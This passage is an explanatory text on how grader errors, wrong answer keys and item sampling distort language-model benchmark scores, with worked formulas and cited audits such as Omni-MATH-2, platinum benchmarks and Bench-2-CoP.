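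A grader may also favour other models from the same company. Roy's grader came from the same company as one of the models it graded, GPT-6.1 Sol. The human reviewer agreed with every sampled grade for that model, but nearly all of the model's replies were good, so favouritism would have been hard to detect.

### Why agreement between models is weaker evidence

A benchmark maker who doubts one model grader may add several others and take a vote. This helps only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. If two graders wrongly accept bad answers at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of bad answers that both accept is

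$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of two graders with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the bad answers. If the weaker grader also makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5%. With a correlation of only 0.25 between their errors, both accept 2.1%, about four times the rate under independence.

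*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

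Some of this overlap would occur even among independent test-takers, who would match more often than chance because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Faulty answer keys also add to the overlap, because two models that both answer a wrongly keyed question correctly are marked as making the same error. If 3% of the keys are wrong, as the overlap between two audits of MMLU suggested, such questions would account for about a fifth of the apparent errors of a model that misses 15%. Faulty keys could also explain some of the higher overlap between strong models.

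Newer evidence also suggests that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models may partly explain the vote's lower accuracy, so the 87% agreement is more direct evidence of shared error.

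Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli which found that a panel of nine leading model graders carried about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of graders has the same error correlation $\rho$, then $n$ of them are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine graders are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44, and at that correlation even a hundred would be worth only 2.3.

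Choosing graders from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. How often each model was wrong mattered more than which family it came from.

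People share errors too, but a benchmark maker can look for pharmacists who trained in different countries and work in different kinds of hospital, whereas the leading models have learned from much of the same public text. Few studies directly compare similarity among models with similarity among people. Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This is only indirect evidence about grading, but together with the studies of shared errors, it is a good reason not to treat three models as equivalent to three people.

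Researchers can check for shared errors without human labels by giving graders a claim and its opposite on separate occasions, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Graders that accept both must be wrong about one of them. The check misses graders that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum number of shared errors and cannot show that a grader makes none.

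Shared errors distort scores most when a grader has no answer key and compares replies with its own answers. Suppose the grader is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, but it loses 5 points on questions that the grader gets wrong and gains 9 where it gives the same wrong answer as the grader, for a score of 64. A stronger model is right on 90, loses 12 points and gains 5 in the same ways, and scores 83. The measured difference between the models is 19 points, although the real difference is 30. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where graders overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

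### Two graders for Omni-MATH-2

An answer key reduces grading errors but does not eliminate them, because the grader still has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, studied this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician first reviewed every problem, and the team edited 647. The team also set aside 247 that no grader could check against a short answer, such as those that asked for a proof or lacked a necessary picture. The remaining 4,181 form the clean part of the new version, Omni-MATH-2.

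Omni-Judge, the grader made for the original benchmark, and the newer GPT-5 mini both graded five models' answers to the clean problems. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini did the grading, but not when Omni-Judge did. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge gave Gemini 12 points less than GPT-5 mini did, but gave Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points more.

Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it treated equivalent answers as different. In one case, the answers were two equal fractions. In a harder case, GPT-5 had simplified the sum given in the key to $\lceil n(n+1)/3 \rceil$, and the mathematicians needed help from several models to confirm that this was correct.

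The 96.4% describes only the disputed answers. Applied to all 338 disagreements, it means that Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 7%, plus any that both graders got wrong. Omni-Judge wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected, so GPT-5's overall score was almost the same with either grader, and comparing only those scores would have made the graders look interchangeable.

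Graders can make the same error, as they did on the problems that the team set aside. When a problem referred to a missing picture and the model correctly replied that it could not be solved without one, both graders marked the reply wrong because it did not match the answer key. Checking only the cases where the graders disagreed would not have revealed these errors.

### When several ratings are defensible

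Ballon and colleagues could settle each dispute with mathematics. But for a criterion such as "the reply is respectful", two labels may both be defensible, which makes it less clear what a good grader should match. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) shows that in such cases, which grader looks best and what people conclude about the models it grades can depend on how raters give their answers, how the researcher combines those answers, and how the researcher measures agreement with the grader.

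Suppose raters judge whether each of 100 replies is respectful. Sixty are clear cases, and raters would accept either label for the other 40. If they have to pick one label, they call all 40 respectful. Grader A does the same but mislabels 10 of the clear replies. Grader B labels all the clear replies correctly but calls 15 of the ambiguous ones disrespectful.

| What raters do | Agreement with grader A | Agreement with grader B |
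|---|---|---|
| Pick one label | 90% | 85% |
| Mark every acceptable label | 90% | 100% |

If raters must choose a single label, the researcher would select grader A, the only grader that makes real mistakes. Letting raters mark every label they find acceptable avoids this. But careless raters can then avoid ever being wrong by accepting both labels, so control items with only one acceptable label are useful.

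As with answer keys, a majority vote hides how divided the raters were. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the grader's output with the share of raters who chose each label. Even if the two match well, the benchmark maker still has to decide how many raters must find a reply respectful for it to pass.

### Correcting model grades with human labels

A grader with known errors can still be useful if people label a small random sample of the outputs it has graded. One method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is prediction-powered inference. It takes the average grade that the model gave to all $N$ outputs and corrects it by the average difference between human and model labels in the sample of $n$:

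$$\text{corrected score} = \bar{f}_N + \left(\bar{y}_n - \bar{f}_n\right).$$

Here $\bar{f}_N$ is the share of all outputs that the grader passes. Within the sample, $\bar{y}_n$ is the share that people pass and $\bar{f}_n$ is the share that the grader passes.

For example, a grader passes 80% of 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 300, it passes 234 (78%), while people pass 216 (72%). The grader's pass rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected score is 80% − 6 points = 74%. The human labels alone would have given 72%, but the grader's lower pass rate on the sample indicates that the sample contained slightly more bad replies than the whole set.

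The corrected estimate is also more precise than one based on the human labels alone. Suppose the 300 replies include 24 that only the grader passed and 6 that only people passed. The 95% margin of error is then about 3.6 points instead of 5.1. Reaching the same precision without the grader would take nearly 600 human labels.

Another approach corrects the score using the grader's two error rates. In the example, the grader passes 97% of the good replies and 29% of the bad ones. The formula used in the previous section to correct the audits of coding benchmarks then gives a score of about 75%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

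A correction for one model may be wrong for another. Suppose a second model's mistakes are harder to spot, so the grader passes 45% of its bad replies, compared with 29% for the first model. If the second model's true score is 80%, correcting with the grader's error rates on the first model would give 85%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend collecting human labels for each combination of grader and model. This adds to the cost, since a leaderboard with 20 models would need 20 sets of human labels.

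How much human labelling a grader can save depends on how closely its labels follow people's. If the model-graded set is very large and the researcher gives the grader's results the best possible weight, each human label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary ones, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 labels worth 400, and they are worth 600 only when the correlation reaches 0.71.

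Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A very good model makes few mistakes, and the grader's errors easily obscure them. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader might judge 90 of those 100 answers correctly. If the grader accepts five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five right ones, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.44 with the correct verdicts, and 300 human labels combined with the grader's verdicts are only as informative as about 370 human labels alone. Even if the grader rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, they are as informative as about 540.

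The limit applies to many comparisons of the newest models, because there may be no grader more accurate than the models being tested. In those cases, the benchmark maker still needs at least half as many human labels as it would need for the same precision without a grader. The limit does not apply when the grader is clearly better than the model under test, for example when a leading model grades small ones.

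## Working out how wrong labels change scores and rankings

A benchmark maker may know from an audit that about 10% of the answer key is wrong but not yet have corrected it. The effect on the published scores and model rankings depends on the share of wrong answers in the key and on whether some models match those wrong answers more often than others.

### The observed score

Let $a$ be a model's true score, the share of items it answers correctly, and let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key. Assume for now that the model is equally accurate on both kinds of item. If the key is right, the model gains a point whenever it answers correctly. If the key is wrong, a correct answer earns nothing, and the model gains a point only when it makes the same mistake as the key. If $m$ is the chance that a mistaken model picks the wrong key's answer, then

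$$\text{observed score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e\,m.$$

A question with four options has three wrong ones, so $m = 1/3$ if mistaken models choose among them at random. With 10% wrong keys, a model with a true score of 95% gets

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 85.7\%,$$

and a model with a true score of 85% gets 77.0%. The better model still leads, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 8.7.

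Rearranging the formula shows why the order holds:

$$\text{observed score} = em + a\,[1 - e(1+m)].$$

The errors multiply every gap between models' scores by the term in square brackets, here 0.867. As long as this term is positive, a higher true score always gives a higher observed score. With $m = 1/3$, it stays positive until three quarters of the keys are wrong. The better model loses more points (9.3 against 8.0) because it has more correct answers, and only a correct answer can lose a point to a wrong key. A model that guesses at random scores 25% with or without the errors.

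Solving the same equation for $a$ shows that an observed score of 80% on this benchmark corresponds to a true score of about 88.5%. The correction is only as accurate as the value of $m$, which is close to zero when the answer is a long number and well above 1/3 when one wrong option is especially tempting.

### Models that reproduce the wrong answers

The order is safe only if all models follow the same formula. Suppose that another model is right on 88% of the items with correct keys but reproduces the wrong key on 80% of the faulty items, perhaps because it has memorised them. It scores

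$$0.88 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 87.2\%$$

and overtakes the model with a true score of 95%, which gets 85.7%. Even if it answers the remaining faulty items correctly, its own true score is only 81.2%, so it is nearly 14 points worse than the model it beats.

More generally, let $r$ be the share of faulty items on which a model matches the wrong key and $f$ the share on which it gives the correct answer. Then

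$$\text{observed score} - \text{true score} = e\,(r - f).$$

Wrong keys can therefore move a score by at most $e$ in either direction, and the gap between two models by at most $2e$. If 3% of the keys are wrong, they cannot alone explain a lead of more than six points. They could explain a two-point lead, but an auditor would have to check how each model answered the faulty items to find out whether they do.

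A match rate near 80% has been observed in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, where the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the wrong labels identified, while its peers agreed with 38%. The unusual agreement appeared on benchmarks of people's preferences between replies but not on factual multiple-choice questions. Contamination could explain it, or the developers may have chosen training data or model versions that did well on the published benchmarks. The models' answers alone cannot separate the two. If each item has two options and 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that matches 78% of the wrong labels scores 2.8 points higher than it would with correct labels, and one that matches 38% scores 1.2 points lower, so reproducing errors gives the first model a four-point advantage.

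### The ceiling

A perfect model gets no points on items with wrong keys, so it scores $1 - e$. This limit hardly matters on a hard new benchmark where the best models score 40%, but it matters a great deal once models approach the ceiling, as the formula shows for a benchmark with 5% wrong keys and $m = 1/3$.

| True score | Observed score | Answers marked wrong | Share of these that were correct |
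|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.7% | 42.3% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

When a model scores near the ceiling, most of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct. Real progress also becomes hard to see. If a developer halves the errors of the model with 98% true accuracy, the share of answers marked wrong falls only from 6.9% to 5.9%. As with GPQA, a model can score above the ceiling only by matching some of the wrong labels.

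Developers often retire a benchmark when scores level off at 90% to 95%, on the assumption that faulty labels explain the rest. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, sampling questions from many of them. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They called the results "platinum benchmarks", on which a model should be able to score 100%.

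The assumption was right for some benchmarks and wrong for others. On 300 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP benchmark, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so faulty questions had caused 77% of the apparent failures. The share was 48% on GSM8K but only 10% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. One of its questions says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

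These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are a poor guide to current models. The more lasting result is that faulty labels can hide genuine failures. After the cleaning, Vendrow and colleagues found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division even when it was already a whole number. Asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils need, it calculated 737 and then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this error 20% of the time.

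The GSM8K results also show that a faulty question does not always lower the ceiling. The team found 27 faulty questions among 300, but dealing with them removed only about five errors from the average model's total, so the models must have given the published answer to most of the 27. All but one were badly written rather than wrongly keyed, and a model can often guess what the author meant or remember the answer. An auditor estimating a ceiling should therefore count wrong keys separately from bad wording.

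Corrections can introduce errors too. One hundred of the team's mathematics questions were also in MMLU-Redux, and the two sets of corrections agreed on 99. On the other question, a reviewer for MMLU-Redux had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What corrections do to rankings

Correcting a benchmark usually changes its scores more than its rankings, as happened with FrontierMath. In an early and much-cited study of this, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known image, text and audio test sets for labels to which a trained classifier assigned low probability. They had five online workers check each suspect item, or a sample of the suspect items in the two largest sets. About half of the suspect items were real errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten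 sets, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of sketches.

When the team removed the errors it had found in ImageNet, the ranking of 34 image classifiers hardly changed. But on the mislabelled images alone, the ranking almost reversed when the team scored the classifiers against corrected labels instead of the original ones. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

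Part of this reversal is arithmetic, because a model that matches an image's wrong label cannot also match the right one. The choice of images probably exaggerated it. The team used a classifier called ResNet-50 to find suspect images, then tested models only on those where the workers preferred the label ResNet-50 had proposed. This favours models that behave like ResNet-50, and ResNet-18 has a similar design. The images made up 2.9% of the test set. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on corrected labels if that share rose to 9%, but a different selection might give a different threshold.

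More recent corrections have also had modest effects on rankings. Guo rescored models on the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet, nearly a third of which have wrong labels. The best model's score changed by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. If most of the change came from the wrongly labelled images, the best model must have matched their wrong labels nearly as often as it correctly named an object in them, so its gains and losses almost cancelled out despite the many wrong labels.

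The medical audit in *From Small to Large* helps explain why rankings can remain stable despite so many faults. Removing the 125 flagged questions, out of 3,076, raised every model's score by two to three points. All twelve models had missed 65 of the flagged questions, which lowered every score equally and so could not affect the order. Only the other 60, on which the four leading models disagreed, could change it.

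The removal changed the relative order of only one pair of models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash had tied at 86.83%, and afterward Flash led by 89.87% to 89.56%. These percentages imply that Pro had matched the key on 28 of the 60 disputed questions and Flash on 19. The top two models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, had been 14 questions apart, so 60 suspect keys could have reversed their order too, but did not. A lead of half a point on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model has more medical knowledge than another.

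The paper also puts the highest attainable score about 3.5 points below 100%, because all twelve models missed 107 questions. This estimate is probably too low, because the auditor found no fault with 42 of those questions and a better model may answer them correctly. The other 65, which the auditor flagged, lower the highest attainable score by at most 2.1 points.

A ranking can also change simply because a shorter benchmark is less precise. *BenchMarker* (2026) accounted for this when testing ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It removed the questions with writing errors, such as unclear wording, and compared the resulting rankings with those from a random selection of the same number of questions. Removing the badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than random selection did. Removing contaminated questions, or questions that models could answer by a shortcut,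 left the order unchanged.

If nobody can correct the labels, a simulation can estimate how sensitive a ranking is to random label errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models' safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, randomly flipped labels at rates based on observed disagreement and repeated this 1,000 times under several assumed error rates. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. The paper acknowledges that this test does not rule out systematic bias. A benchmark could pass it and still rank first a model that had memorised incorrect answer keys.

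### One label each for more items

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for finding out which of two models is more accurate, labeling more items once is usually better than labeling fewer items several times. For example, a benchmark maker planning to collect 3,000 labels could label 3,000 items once, or label 1,000 items three times and take the majority. The second option gives a more accurate answer key, and many benchmark makers prefer it, but the first is usually better for comparing two models' accuracy.

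Their theorem covers items with two possible labels, such as safe and unsafe. An item scores +1 if only the better model matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. The better model wins the comparison if the total is positive. If the better model's true lead is $\varepsilon$ and each label is right with probability $q$, the average score per item is $(2q-1)\,\varepsilon$. The factor $2q - 1$ is the shrinkage from the score formula with $e = 1-q$ and $m = 1$, where $m = 1$ because a mistaken model has only one wrong label to choose.

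Over $n$ items, the expected total grows in proportion to $n$, but its random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is therefore proportional to

$$(2q-1)\sqrt{n}.$$

If annotators are right 80% of the time, labeling 3,000 items once each gives a signal of $0.6 \times \sqrt{3000} = 32.9$. The same number of labels could instead cover 1,000 items three times each. The majority label would then be right 89.6% of the time, but the signal would fall to $0.792 \times \sqrt{1000} = 25.0$, which is what about 1,740 single labels would give.

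Suppose two models disagree on 10% of items, with the better one right on 6% and the worse one on 4%. The better model would score higher about 98% of the time with single labels and about 94% of the time with majorities of three.

Single labels win because a second or third label usually confirms a label that was already right, whereas a new item may be one on which the models differ. If $Q_k$ is the accuracy of a majority of $k$ labels, single labels have the stronger signal whenever

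$$\sqrt{k} > \frac{2Q_k - 1}{2q - 1}.$$

For $k = 3$, the right-hand side equals $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1.5, while $\sqrt{3}$ is about 1.73. The result therefore holds whenever annotators are right more than half the time.

This comparison of signals relies on rough limits on the probability of picking the worse model, so it is not yet a proof. To prove the result, Dorner and Hardt used Cramér's theorem, which describes exactly how fast that probability falls as the number of items grows. Their proof applies to sufficiently large budgets. For smaller budgets, they checked by computer nearly five billion combinations of label accuracy, model accuracy and the gap between models, and single labels consistently did best.

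Despite the theorem, Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per item for a small initial sample, as in the standard procedure for measuring agreement, and one label per item after that. Someone comparing only two particular models can save even more labels by labelling just the items on which the models' answers differ, since the other items add zero to the difference between the two scores.

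### When several labels are better

The theorem applies to deciding which model is better, but not to estimating how good either one is. On two-option items, if annotators are right 80% of the time, a model with a true score of 95% would have an observed score of 77% with single labels and 85.6% with the majority label of three annotators. A hospital that needs to know whether a model gives unsafe advice in fewer than 1% of replies should therefore pay for more accurate labels, or at least measure the annotators' error rate and correct the score for it.

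The theorem also assumes that label errors do not favour the worse model. More precisely, labels must be at least as accurate on items where only the better model is right as on items where only the worse one is. Return to the models that are right on 6% and 4% of items when they disagree, and suppose that the labels are right 70% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second. With single labels, the expected lead of the better model is

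$$0.4 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 4 = -0.8 \text{ points},$$

so it appears to be worse, and collecting more single labels would only make the wrong result more certain. With majorities of seven, it would lead by about 0.5 points.

Dorner and Hardt argue that the assumption is natural because the items a better model misses tend to be the hardest, which annotators are also more likely to mislabel. This is plausible for photographs of everyday objects, but less convincing when models know more than the annotators, because most annotators may mislabel a question that only the stronger model answers correctly. Repeated labels help in that case only if each annotator is still more likely to be right than wrong.

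When items vary in difficulty, a related assumption is that majority voting does not improve the labels mainly on items that favour the better model. If it does, collecting several labels per item could work better than collecting one.

Finally, the theorem assumes that new items are free, which is reasonable for a company with millions of unlabelled user messages but not for a benchmark of expert-written questions. Suppose that annotators are right 80% of the time, writing an item costs as much as five labels, and the whole budget is worth 3,000 labels. The budget would cover 500 items with one label each, for a signal of 13.4, or 375 items with three labels each, for a signal of 15.3. At this accuracy, three labels per item are better than one whenever an item costs more than about 1.7 labels to write. If the number of items is fixed, extra labels are the only way to strengthen the signal.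 With 1,000 items, going from one label each to three raises it from 19.0 to 25.0.

Dorner and Hardt leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two options, where the most popular answer may win without a majority. They also suggest that a more flexible scheme could narrow the gap, for example by collecting two labels per item and a third only when the first two differ. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, this scheme needs an average of 2.32 labels per item, so 3,000 labels would cover about 1,290 items. The signal would be 28.5, higher than with three labels for every item but still below the 32.9 from single labels.

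## Checking that the tasks cover the claimed capability

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark's tasks may not represent the capability named in a claim. Sampling validity, which psychologists usually call content validity, is how well the tasks represent that capability. To check it, an auditor looks at which tasks the benchmark makers included, which they left out, and what other skills the included tasks require.

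### From the claim to the items

The check has five steps.

1. Write down the claim in the words that people will use when they quote the score.
2. Define the capability, including what does not count as an example of it, and divide it into parts.
3. List tasks that would show each part.
4. Sort the benchmark's items by part and count them.
5. Narrow the claim to the parts that have enough items, or write new items for the others.

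It matters to define the capability before reading the items, because someone who reads the items first will tend to define the capability as whatever they happen to test. Sorting the items is also a form of labelling, so it needs the usual check of agreement between labellers.

### A claim of general reasoning

Suppose a company announces that its model has "strong general reasoning" because it answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. The questions come from law, medicine, physics and mathematics exams, and each has four options.

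An auditor first needs a definition of reasoning. One possibility is "reaching a correct conclusion that neither the question nor memory supplies directly", which excludes recalling a fact or repeating a memorised solution. The auditor then divides reasoning into parts, thinks of a task for each part, and sorts the 500 questions by part.

| Part of reasoning | A task that would show it | Questions |
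|---|---|---|
| Deducing what follows from rules | Decide from a lease whether the tenant may leave early | 140 |
| Working with quantities | Calculate a dose from a patient's weight | 120 |
| Choosing between explanations | Decide which fault best explains a machine's readings | 60 |
| Finding a rule from examples | Work out a grammar rule from ten sentences in an invented language | 10 |
| Planning under constraints | Draw up a rota for twelve nurses | 0 |
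| Noticing missing information | Say that a problem needs one more measurement | 0 |
| None (recall only) | | 170 |

The exam has no questions on planning or on noticing missing information, and under this definition a third of its questions need no reasoning. It has ten questions on finding a rule. If the model got seven of them right, the 95% interval for its score on such questions would run from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be useful.

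Suppose the model also answered 165 of the 170 recall questions correctly. That leaves 258 correct answers to the 320 questions on deduction, quantities and explanations, or 81%. The company could then say that its model "answered 81% of multiple-choice exam questions requiring deduction, calculation or diagnosis in four subjects". Another auditor might divide reasoning differently, but publishing the table would show readers the basis for the claim.

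### What the questions measure by accident

Even the 81% reflects factual recall as well as reasoning, because most exam questions require both a fact and an inference. If we ignore lucky guesses, a model that gets 95% of the facts and 80% of the inferences right will score 76%, and so will a model with those two percentages reversed, although it is much better at reasoning. The auditor can separate the two skills by testing the facts on their own, or by adding the necessary facts to each question and seeing how much the score rises.

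The answer format also affects the score. If a model solves a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, then

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't solve a question, a score of 81% corresponds to solving 75% of the questions. If it can always rule out two wrong options without solving the question, the same score corresponds to solving only 62%. Requiring written answers instead of offering options would show the difference, but the benchmark would need a more complicated grader.

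A required answer format can also hide ability, since a correct answer in the wrong form may get no credit. Testing the model on very easy questions in the same format would show how often this happens.

When a benchmark reuses an exam written for people, the exam's constraints can limit what a model's score shows. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how it handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

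### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers do the work needed to support their claims. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then chose the 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a standard list of questions about each one.

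They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

Many benchmark makers also chose items because they were easy to obtain (convenience sampling). Bean and colleagues give the share as 27% in their recommendations, but in their results section they report that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and another 27% used it alongside other methods, which would make the total 39%. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

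Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These percentages are based on labels that were only moderately reliable. Two reviewers coded 46 of the articles, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 on Brennan and Prediger's kappa, which uses the same formula as Bennett's S. On a yes-or-no question, 0.52 corresponds to 76% raw agreement. Reviewers can probably agree easily on whether an article reports a statistical test, but whether a definition is "contested" is much more a matter of opinion. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it does not cover every test that developers cite.

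Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the link between the tasks and the claim.

Error analysis is a useful check on coverage because it starts from what models did rather than what the benchmark's makers intended. If most wrong answers on a reasoning benchmark come from misread instructions, the benchmark largely tests instruction following. Its makers have better grounds for claiming that it tests reasoning if most wrong answers come from faulty inferences.

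Bean and colleagues applied their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Its developers had written new problems and described the skills involved as reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they had not analysed the errors or kept back a private set of items. The team judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They were more cautious about treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general, because nobody had measured how much each skill contributed to it.

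### Comparing benchmarks with the EU's list

An auditor can also begin with someone else's list of capabilities. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, written for developers of general-purpose models, lists capabilities and tendencies that could create large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common falsehoods.

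The list has 13 capabilities, such as planning over long periods, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions related to hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

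The 61.6% is the average of six shares, which range from 7% for a benchmark about social bias to 93% for TruthfulQA. It also depends on a broad definition of hallucination. Most of the relevant questions came from MMLU, where the label applied because any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. A model that picks the wrong option in a chemistry exam may not know the answer, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that the label does not distinguish this from making something up.

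A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the labels. Experts had labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the model's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. Agreement was good overall, but some labels are doubtful. The model marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as relevant to a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of academic questions with fixed answers. It gave the hallucination label to the same number, so it may have attached both labels to one large block of questions. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

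The labels for handling several kinds of media have a similar problem. MMLU, a text-only benchmark, contributed 6,649 of the questions with these labels. Many of them describe a diagram in words, so answering them correctly doesn't show that a model can interpret an image.

The zeros are more believable, because school exams and tests of common sense are unlikely to include questions about escaping oversight. The experts' sample probably contained no such questions either, so it could not show whether the labelling model would recognise one.

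The zeros apply only to the six benchmarks in the study. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks focused on coding or mathematics, although coding benchmarks may be relevant to automated AI research. Their survey of developers' reports found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which works on biological risks, but those tests were not among the six. The study is good evidence that nobody can establish a model's safety from these benchmarks, but it does not show that developers never test for the missing capabilities.

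The study counts 115,700 MMLU questions, but the standard test set has only 14,042, so most of the questions counted probably come from the practice material distributed with it. Counting only the test set could change MMLU's share for each label, but probably not the finding that MMLU has no questions on self-replication.

### Rating items for the abilities they require

Assigning each item to a capability shows whether the benchmark tests that capability, but not how much of it the items demand. An easy sum and an olympiad problem both require quantitative reasoning, but the olympiad problem requires much more. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) addresses this by rating how much of each ability every item demands.

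Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely a model is to have been exposed to the item before, and volume, which reflects how long the task would take a competent person. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

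Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Its rubric describes every level and gives three examples of each. As a rule of thumb, with each step up, about a tenth as many people should be able to solve an item. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check the method, five members of the research team rated 900 items, three to an item, then discussed the larger disagreements and settled on one rating per item. Agreement averaged 0.83 between people before the discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the final human ratings.

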